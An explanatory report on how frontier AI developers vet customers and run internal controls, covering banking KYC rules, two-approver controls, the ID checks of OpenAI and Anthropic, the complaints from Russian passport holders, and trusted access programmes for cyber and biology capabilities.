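# Customer vetting and internal controls at frontier AI developers

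## What are customer vetting and internal control, and why does growth strain them?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell individuals, businesses and governments access to them. Customer vetting means finding out who the buyers are and what they want the model for. Internal control is broader and includes the processes a company uses to make reasonably sure that its staff and systems follow the law and company policies. A developer that promises to keep a dangerous capability away from unknown users needs both, because someone has to check the users and someone else has to notice if the checking stops.

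Customer vetting comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC), and internal control comes from accounting.

### Know your customer, as banks do it

The law firm Chapman traces the American rules to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress amended in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes the detailed requirements. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) sets out four core elements: identify the customer, identify the owners, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it. Only the owner check was new; banks already had to do the rest, explicitly or implicitly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. *Recommendation 10*, from FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, shows that this standard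 has the same four elements. In practice, banks also screen customers against sanctions lists, which makes five steps.

Identifying the customer means collecting a name, date of birth, address and government ID number, then checking them against an independent source, such as a passport, a driving licence, other records or a reference from another bank. People often use "KYC" to mean only this step, but the narrower term is identity verification.

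A company can sign a contract without revealing who owns or controls it, so banks also identify its beneficial owners. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as anyone who owns 25% or more of the customer, directly or indirectly, plus one person who runs it, so every company has between one and five.

In FinCEN's example, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60% of A and Betty owns 40%. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B. Allan therefore indirectly owns 30% of the customer, which is above the threshold. Carl and Diane own 16⅔% each, too little to reach it. Betty's 20% through A and 16⅔% through B are each below the threshold but add up to 36⅔%, so a bank that looked at each company separately would miss the largest owner. FinCEN lets the bank rely on what the customer's representative tells it instead of investigating for itself, unless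 the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

Next the bank checks the names it has gathered against government lists of people and organisations it is illegal to do business with. Sanctions law is separate from the rules on customer due diligence, and FATF likewise covers targeted sanctions over weapons proliferation in a separate recommendation. But the screening depends on the owner check, since a sanctioned person has a strong reason to keep his name off the contract. FinCEN gave preventing sanctions evasion as one of its reasons for requiring banks to identify owners.

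The bank then rates the customer's risk. It asks what the account is for, works out what normal activity would look like, and decides how much scrutiny the customer warrants. Riskier customers get deeper checks, called enhanced due diligence. FinCEN largely lets the bank decide what form these checks take. The bank may look for owners below the 25% threshold, or it may reasonably conclude that more names would not help and monitor the account more closely instead.

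The last step, monitoring and reporting, continues for as long as the account does. The bank compares what the customer does with what it said it would do, reports suspicious transactions to the government, and keeps the file current. A February 2026 FinCEN order makes this step more important. Banks used to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened another account. Now they may do so only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the old information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. This avoids much repetition but relies on someone noticing the new facts.

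Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed KYC for the cloud companies that rent out the computing power for training large models. They pointed out that a seller cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can cut off access at any moment and already knows how much computing power each customer uses. Both advantages also apply to developers that serve their models over the internet, although the proposal does not cover such developers. They face a difficulty that banks mostly avoid, because requests to a model are free text, without the set amount, payee and date of a payment, and a security engineer and a criminal hacker may type much the same thing.

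### Internal control and the two-approver rule

FinCEN wants banks to carry out KYC checks and also wants evidence that the checks happen. Its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* calls for written policies and procedures covering each core requirement. A bank's anti-money-laundering programme must also include internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer and staff training.

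The usual framework for internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five American accounting and finance associations. COSO first published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It defines internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, that a company meets its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The process has five components, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any high-risk account before it goes live.

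COSO's "control environment" is the attitude of an organization's leaders, which here means whether management backs a reviewer who turns away a very large customer. "Risk assessment" means deciding what could go wrong and therefore which accounts count as high-risk. The two approvals are a "control activity". "Information and communication" covers whether the second approver sees the ownership file and the first approver's doubts, or only the customer's name and an approval button. "Monitoring activities" check whether the controls are working. For example, someone might sample live accounts every quarter and look for both approvals. Internal audit, a unit independent of management, may also do this.

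The rule is only one sentence long, so two offices could follow it quite differently. A standard operating procedure (SOP) turns it into instructions. An analyst assembles the file and records a risk rating. A first approver reads the file and writes down a reason for the decision. A second approver, from another team, does the same, with no deadline set by the sales department. The system stores each approver's name, time of approval and reason, and the account can't be opened until all of these are recorded. The record matters as much as the sequence, because without it nobody can later check whether an approval was careful or whether it happened at all.

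Putting the second approver on another team applies segregation of duties, the principle that no single person should be able to carry out a transaction from start to finish and also hide a mistake in it. A salesperson who earns commission on an account should not approve it. They should not set its risk rating either, because an account rated "low" never reaches the approvers.

Controls also differ in when they act. The two-approver rule is preventive because it stops a bad account before it does harm. A weekly check of live high-risk accounts against the approval records is a detective control, which finds accounts that got through without approval. Suspending such an account, completing its review and fixing the form that let it through are corrective. A company needs all three because prevention is never complete and detection achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds.

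Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its public share sale gives a real example of late detection. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic books revenue as it delivers the service, so the customer has already used the model by the time the company finds a violation and cuts off access. The company also warned that some users come back through replacement accounts, which limits correction as well as detection. It expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September and expects the share to fall, but the estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed.

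A control can fail in two ways, and auditors test for them separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people followed it. The two-approver rule fails on design if both approvers report to the head of sales, or if the software lets one person approve twice. Operating effectiveness is whether people did follow the control over a period. If the design is sound but an auditor samples forty high-risk accounts from the past six months and finds that five have only one approval, the rule failed in operation. In financial reporting, a serious enough flaw of either kind counts as a "material weakness". The distinction between design and operation matters for outsiders who judge AI developers by their published policies, because a policy can at best show that a control is well designed.

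### How customers reach a model

Every check described so far requires the developer to know that the customer exists, which depends on how the customer gets access to the model. An individual may use a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude. A programmer may connect software to the model through an application programming interface (API). A company may buy access through a cloud provider's marketplace or from a reseller. The table shows the typical arrangement for each channel, but contracts vary, and some large customers negotiate terms under which the developer does not store their requests.

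| Channel | Who deals with the developer | What the developer can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The user | Email or phone number, payment details, device and rough location, conversations | Whether the name is real, unless the developer checks a document; who else shares the login |
| API | A programmer or company | The account holder, billing details, volume, the requests its software sends | The people using the customer's own product, unless the customer passes on an identifier for each |
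| Cloud marketplace | The cloud provider, and sometimes the customer | Usage totals and whatever else the contract provides | Often the identity evidence; where the cloud provider runs the model itself, often the requests too |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's identity and its combined traffic | The buyers behind it |

The further down the table a sales channel is, the more the developer relies on an intermediary to do the vetting. In the two-approver example, the approvers could study a reseller's file carefully and still know nothing about its thousand customers. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, so about $8 billion came from customers whom another company may know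 better than Anthropic does.

### What growth does to the checks

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it had grown twelvefold to $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported from the amended prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. $5.4 billion of that increase came in the last quarter.

Staff numbers also rose, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Revenue per employee, measured over the preceding twelve months, rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The headcount figures imply that at least four in five employees had worked there for less than two years.

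Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.3 billion, so the 5% to 7% from rule-breaking customers is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Even the low end is more than the whole company took in during the third quarter of 2025. Fried noted that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, the practice of querying a model on a huge scale to train another one on its answers.

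Revenue is an imperfect guide to the vetting workload because it can grow when existing customers use more, which adds no new customers to vet. Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in those nine months, 250 customers pay $10 million or more a year, and nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million. A company with thousands of employees can afford to have people examine 2,000 customers one at a time. Smaller customers are harder to vet because there are far more of them and each brings in much less money to pay for a review.

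Controls that rely on individual judgment are likely to fail first under this growth, mostly because human review is harder to scale than software. Software can check twelve times as many names against a sanctions list if it runs on more computers, but a person cannot read twelve times as many ownership files. Suppose the developer in the example receives 20 high-risk applications a week, and each takes an hour from each of two approvers. That is 40 hours of work a week, or one full-time job. If applications grow twelvefold, the work grows to 480 hours. If the review team grows 5.6-fold, as Anthropic's total headcount did over a somewhat longer period, it has 224 hours available, which leaves each approver 28 minutes per file instead of an hour.

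The company can let a queue build up, in which case the sales staff will complain, or narrow the definition of high-risk, or let people read faster. The last happens most easily, because nobody has to decide on it and the records still show two approvals for every account. But suppose a careful approver misses one bad application in ten. Two who work independently would together miss one in a hundred, though real approvers share some blind spots and would do worse. If the second is short of time and trusts the first, the pair misses one in ten. New staff make this more likely, because much of what an experienced reviewer knows about suspicious files is not in the SOP, and a newcomer has good reason to defer to whoever signed first.

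A single wrong setting in an automated check admits every account it affects until somebody finds the error. Automated checks also handle unforeseen cases poorly. The sensible response to growth is probably to automate routine comparisons and have people judge the few files that need it, while measuring how long reviewers spend on each file and how often the second reviewer disagrees with the first.

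AI developers can also give the judgment to their own models. Anthropic already relies on its model, Claude, for a large and growing share of its code and research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as that reliance deepens. A model acting as the second approver would clear the queue in minutes, but the developer would have to find out whether it catches the applications that the first approver misses or misses the same ones.

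## Which ordinary users and developers must prove who they are?

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude probably never have to show an identity document. OpenAI asks for one mainly when a developer wants particular models or features. Anthropic asks when an account looks suspicious, and sometimes when a customer wants certain capabilities. For the most dangerous capabilities, AI companies vet users more deeply through trusted access programmes.

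The table lists the ordinary checks, mostly from two help pages, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI covers consumers in a separate short notice, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which allows no exceptions for users who are asked to verify. "Undisclosed" means the company's help pages omit the detail. "Not examined" means the comparison does not cover that company, which may have strict checks or none.

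| Developer | Consumer | Individual API developer | Business | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Occasionally a government ID, to check eligibility | For some models and features, a government ID and sometimes a selfie; one account or organisation per person | Legal name, address and activities or intended use; on request, a registration or tax number, official documents and proof of authority to act; for some products, an ID check as well | Which consumers it asks; why it refused a particular applicant |
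| Anthropic | Confirmation of being 18 or over; for some accounts, a government ID and sometimes a live selfie | No separate rule on the help page; the check for individuals may apply | When prompted, legal name, address and registration number, plus the representative's ID and sometimes a selfie | What exactly triggers a check; which API uses do; how long the vendor keeps the documents |
| Google, xAI, Meta | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

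### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI launched its check, called Verified Organisation, in April 2025 to let developers unlock its most advanced models. It verified organisations mainly through one person's ID. Singh (2025) reported that an organisation needed a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and that some organisations would not qualify.

The check now has two parts, and the product determines which parts a customer must complete. Advertisers, for example, need only the business part. The customer starts from a prompt in the account that received the request. For the business part, they enter the organisation's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and what it does or why it wants OpenAI's products. OpenAI may also ask for a registration or tax number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is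 authorised to act for the organisation. It may compare the answers with government registers and screen the organisation for risk before it approves the request, declines it or asks for more information.

For the identity part, the applicant photographs a physical government ID that shows their full name, date of birth and portrait. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards if they come from a country on its list. It does not accept expired cards, photocopies, screenshots or digital licences. OpenAI may then ask for a selfie to compare with the portrait.

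Approval may not carry over to another product or workspace, and some models also need a separate review. Rejected customers keep the access they already had, but the decision is hard to contest. OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions and does not let anyone override a result manually. On the company's forum, a developer with the username ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture of an ID, being rejected, and then finding that the organisation could not apply again. OpenAI now tells rejected customers in the notice whether they can retry or appeal.

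At launch, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as both Singh and Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. OpenAI's help page no longer mentions 90 days. It now states that an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. Read literally, this is much stricter than the old limit, which allowed about four new organisations a year, because OpenAI gives no date on which the ID becomes usable again.

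API accounts are easier to create than passports, so without the limit one willing person could vouch for dozens of organisations whose real users OpenAI would know nothing about. The limit also inconveniences honest people with more than one company and freelancers who set up accounts for several clients.

OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the company would also use the check to block developers from hostile countries, enforce usage limits and protect its models from intellectual property theft. It also suggested that a verified name would let OpenAI trace a harmful answer that got past a model's safeguards back to a real person. That seems plausible, although tracing works only if the verified person is the one typing.

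### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began checks in April 2026, a year after OpenAI, and chose the vendor Persona to run them. The user picks the region that issued their document, uploads a photo of it and, if Persona asks, takes a live selfie. Anthropic told users at launch that this typically takes under five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

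Anthropic requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and accepts IDs from most countries. Like OpenAI, it rejects photocopies, screenshots, mobile driving licences and student cards. Someone who verifies an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covered only individuals, so the business check is newer. A user whose check fails can try several times and then contact Anthropic through a help form. A banned user must file a separate appeal.

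Anthropic's descriptions of what triggers an identity check don't quite match. Its help page lists the use of certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety and compliance reasons as occasions when a prompt may appear. In April a spokesperson described the triggers more narrowly, as a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive, as quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorised resale of access, or access from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, can also lead to a check.

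Anthropic then wrote the checks into its privacy policy. It published the new version on 8 June 2026, and the policy took effect on 8 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). According to the summary in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to the consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. Business plans and the developer platform fall under other agreements. ConductAtlas's side-by-side copy of the old and new texts shows a new category, "Verification Data". It includes an image of the ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, "facial geometry templates" (numerical maps of a face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data), and the result of the check.

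The new policy attracted much more attention than the April rollout. In response, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman stressed that it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and said it was meant to let them appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By his description, the ID check helps people who would otherwise lose their accounts.

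This may well accurately describe Anthropic's practice in June, but the policy is broader. It allows checks "in certain circumstances", without saying which, and the help page includes triggers that involve no suspicion. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic had released no totals for checks or account closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot test the word "small" either. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) guessed at another motive, restoring foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after a US order blocked it in June, but the checks had started two months before the order.

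### Age, identity and country

Developers ask for documents to find out whether a user is an adult, who the user is, or whether the user is in a country (or works for a company) that the developer serves. Public discussion often confuses these three purposes, probably because a passport is relevant to each.

An adult can pass Claude's age check without showing an identity document or giving Anthropic their name. Claude is for adults only, and new users must confirm that they are 18 or over. If Anthropic later sees signs that a user is younger, it disables the account and emails a link to a different vendor, Yoti. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists three ways to pass: a selfie that software uses to estimate the user's age, a photo of an ID, or proof of age from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the selfie or document once it has a result, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

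An identity check has to connect the user to a particular person, so it needs an ID document. Anthropic's privacy policy covers both kinds of check in a single clause, but the data handling differs. Persona keeps the ID images for a period that Anthropic sets, while Yoti deletes them immediately.

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's country-based usage rules exclude three groups: people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China, companies registered there along with their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from those countries hold a controlling stake. Business customers accept the same country rules for themselves and their users under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*.

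A passport does not settle any of these points. It is good evidence of citizenship, but citizenship is not one of the published criteria. Under those criteria, a Russian software engineer living in Wellington is eligible if she works for a New Zealand company, but not if she works for a company registered in Moscow. To tell the two cases apart, Anthropic needs to know her employer, which neither the passport nor the selfie shows.

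OpenAI also excludes customers in countries that the US regards as adversaries, but The Information reported after Anthropic's rollout that OpenAI did not require ID to enforce this. It described a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who suddenly lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after Anthropic announced its ID rule. He did not know whether the rule was the cause, and he switched to OpenAI's equivalent over the weekend. If other customers did the same, Anthropic's check moved them to a competitor that has the same prohibition but enforces it less strictly.

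### What a passport and a selfie establish

Suppose Maria, a contractor, verifies an account with her passport and a live selfie. The developer can now be fairly confident that the passport is genuine and hers, and that she was in front of the camera that day. It does not know that she works for a chemicals company or what she is building. It also cannot know that she will share the login with two colleagues next week and leave the firm in the spring. The account will then remain verified in her name, though she no longer uses it.

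This covers the first of the five steps that banks follow. OpenAI's business form goes a little further. It asks about the organisation's activities or intended use, and OpenAI may also request proof that the applicant can act for the organisation. The stated use is helpful mainly if somebody later compares it with what the account does.

The check is still useful because it makes returning through replacement accounts, as some of Anthropic's banned customers do, harder. Email addresses are free to create, but most people have only two or three identity documents. The check only helps, though, if returning users have to take it. OpenAI requires it for particular models, so a banned developer who wants those models again has to show a document again. Anthropic mostly checks accounts it has already flagged, so a returning user can carry on under a new email address until the new account also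 looks suspicious.

Checking every new account would close this gap, but it would require collecting documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong, which raises serious objections.

### Privacy and exclusion

Stored passport and face data is worth stealing. The Miami Herald pointed out that people cannot change their faces as they can a password, so a breach or a government subpoena could still expose them years later. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that face templates may count as biometric information under state privacy laws.

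Persona also bothers some users. Its investors include Founders Fund, the firm Peter Thiel started, and Thiel also holds a stake in Anthropic. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks earlier in 2026 but backed off after its users objected.

Anthropic responds that it collects the minimum it needs, does not train models on the data, and does not copy the images to its own systems. Persona stores them encrypted, and Anthropic's staff view them through Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal. The contract lets Persona use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. These limits are sensible, and it is probably better that the company holding a user's conversations does not also store the images.

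The reply is weakest on deletion. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the documents, but its spokesperson would not say how long that is, according to the Miami Herald. The newspaper contrasted this with the games company Roblox, another Persona customer, which says it deletes user images immediately after processing. In June, Anthropic's help page still told users that Persona had to delete the data in line with retention limits, but Anthropic had removed that sentence by November. The page still names Persona as the company that holds the images, but the passages on contractual limits and on who shares the data now refer to "fraud prevention partners". The contracts may not have changed, but users now have less information about what happens to their data.

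Developers have a reason to keep some record of an identity document. Without one, they could not recognise the document if a banned user presented it again, and OpenAI could not enforce its limit of one organisation per person. But recognising a document may not require a picture of it. A developer could keep a scrambled code derived from the document number, and delete the photograph and face template once the period for appeals had passed.

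Identity checks can also exclude people who have no passport or driving licence, have only a digital ID, or have a document from a country that isn't on the list. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which helps migrants, and Anthropic's age check can be completed without a document. But neither company describes an alternative identity check for people without acceptable ID.

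Both companies can reply that few customers face a check. The harm to OpenAI's developers is also limited, because those who fail keep access to the models they already had and miss only the new ones. Anthropic's check is harsher because it can apply to a paying customer who has built their work around Claude, and someone without an acceptable document may be unable to use the appeal that Aciman described.

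### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026, Claude users with Russian documents began complaining on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them immediately after they submitted their passports to Persona. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected several cases. One man said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He used a paid plan for work and personal projects, and Anthropic had charged him for it two days before the block. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. Another user said that he could still export his old conversations but not start new ones, and that his appeal failed.

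A user in Georgia published a letter that he said was Anthropic's explanation. According to the letter, which did not name a violation, automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations on the account and staff had confirmed them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently established that the letter was authentic or that nationality alone had caused any of the bans. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints or confirmed a cause.

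Anthropic's system may reject Russian passports. That is the simplest explanation, and it fits the timing and the range of countries where the users lived. But Anthropic's published rules do not mention citizenship, and the people who complained are not a random sample. Anthropic says it mostly checks accounts it already suspects, so many of these users may have been close to a ban before they uploaded anything. Russians who passed the check had little reason to post about it.

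Anthropic may also have treated the passport as weak evidence that the user lived in Russia or worked for a Russian company, and banned the account when other evidence, such as an earlier connection from an unsupported country, supported the same conclusion. According to Meduza, the bans reached people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which would fit a system that checks for proof of residence. The man in New Zealand had a long visa, but it would not have helped him if Anthropic never requested it.

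Reports from users in China, which Anthropic also excludes, are mixed. EconoTimes described one user who passed review with a Chinese passport but later lost access, and another who was approved on 31 October, then faced a second review and had their account closed on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. These cases are evidence against a blanket ban on every excluded nationality, though Anthropic could still treat Russian documents differently.

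If a passport does stand in for location, the control wrongly shuts out Russians who have moved abroad and are eligible under the published rules, and it misses Moscow residents who hold foreign passports. Anthropic could fix much of this by asking flagged users for proof of residence and telling banned users which rule they were banned under, so that eligible users know what to send with an appeal.

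## How are users vetted for the most dangerous capabilities?

The strongest models can find flaws in software, write working attacks on those flaws, and help design viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict these abilities in ordinary accounts and offer them to customers who pass more checks, through trusted access programmes. These checks resemble the enhanced due diligence that banks apply to riskier customers. Approved customers often get the same model as everyone else, with fewer restrictions.

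The developers vet people because a request's wording often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a defender or an attacker. A filter that checks only the request has to block both or help both.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join, according to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*. Users whom OpenAI's misuse controls had cut off from the model could also use the programme to regain access. By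 April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported.

The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and it reduces refusals on some general models. Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests that the system's owner has authorised. It is open only to organisations and covers more models, including a specialised one called GPT-5.6 Cyber. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. In both tiers, access stays off until someone turns it on for particular users or projects.

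OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor measures how useful the applicant is, not how dangerous. Someone who maintains widely used software would presumably do better on it than an equally honest consultant with three local clients. OpenAI does not publish how it weighs these factors against each other, but it says that a purchase or commercial contract cannot guarantee access.

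Individual members must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and register a hardware security key, a small device that stores a sign-in credential that can't be copied. The key makes an account much harder to take over with a stolen password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* listed the deadline for existing members as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's help page now lists 1 October. According to OpenAI, members who switch off the stronger account security or no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval. They must then repeat the identity check and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

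A valid document does not guarantee admission either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant complained that OpenAI refused them after they passed its vendor's document check. As with OpenAI's organisation check, support staff could not override or explain the result. OpenAI evidently also uses criteria that applicants do not know.

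Companies also sign a contract, which appears in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of OpenAI's application form. They must tell OpenAI if anything on their application changes, keep outsiders from using their credentials, and report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or its business, which could include commercial reasons. If someone misuses a customer's approved credentials and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay, without the usual limits on its liability.

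### Project Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first limited access to a small group that it chose itself. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead, under *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own systems first. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

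A week later, Anthropic released the same model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards. A US export order interrupted access to both models that month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

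Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos models through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which previously loosened restrictions only on less capable models. The program has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability checks, and it is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access lets organisations write attack tools and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. It allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, the top tier, allows up to 25 users and is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

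### Biology access

OpenAI has several access routes for biologists. One, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, offers its general models for legitimate life-science work. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. The form also covers the institution's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. An older scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI.

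OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own access programme, which opened to US enterprise customers in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance, and use the model in a secure environment limited to approved users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. The Research tier gives access to the newest model and requires further approval. Laboratories at American universities can apply separately through their lead scientist.

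Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a Mythos model with safeguards adapted to professional biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but neither announcement lists the evidence applicants need.

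### Who decides, and for how long?

In the table, "none published" means that the companies' announcements, application forms and help pages cited here describe none.

| Programme | Who decides | Evidence | Length of approval | Outside review of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity or organisation check, security work, intended use; a hardware key for individuals | None published | None published; OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision |
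| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Identity or business check, description of work, security controls; proof of expertise or authority for higher tiers | None published | None published; applicants may reapply after seven days |
| Project Glasswing, before October 2026 | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government on expansion | Importance of the applicant's software, and its security controls; no checklist published | None published; members move to the new top tier | None published |
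| OpenAI biology access | OpenAI | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, governance and security | None published | None published; GPT-Rosalind applicants can ask OpenAI's support staff about next steps |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | None published | None published | None published |

If a customer's approval has no expiry date, the developer has no scheduled time to review that customer again. For example, a competitor might buy an approved company and replace its security team. OpenAI's contract requires the company to report the change, but this helps only if the company complies or OpenAI notices the change itself. Annual renewal would require a new review, but it would also make the review queue much longer.

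New security rules partly serve the same purpose. OpenAI's hardware-key deadline required existing individual members to meet a new condition or lose access. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access customers to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and give up long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model. These rules cover only account security, so a customer can meet them even if its owners or purpose have changed completely.

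Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, but Anthropic reserves it only for cases where it sees activity that violates its policies. This protects customers somewhat more than OpenAI's wording, although Anthropic still judges whether a violation occurred.

### A small security firm applies

A hypothetical firm in Ohio has eight employees, three of whom run penetration tests for local hospitals. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, the firm first needs an Enterprise or API account. An administrator then submits one application for the whole firm and completes Anthropic's usual business check.

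The firm must then attest to its security controls, which include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic enforces some requirements through software. For example, the part of an API account that has Red Team Access stays inactive until the administrator turns off API keys. Anthropic does not state whether it verifies the background checks or relies on the firm's attestation.

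The applicant must next prove its competence. An established testing firm can do this with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Ohio firm has neither, but Anthropic publishes an alternative for smaller firms. They must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about their services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. The Ohio firm meets all four conditions, but Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee approval, and it does not publish how it makes the rest of the decision.

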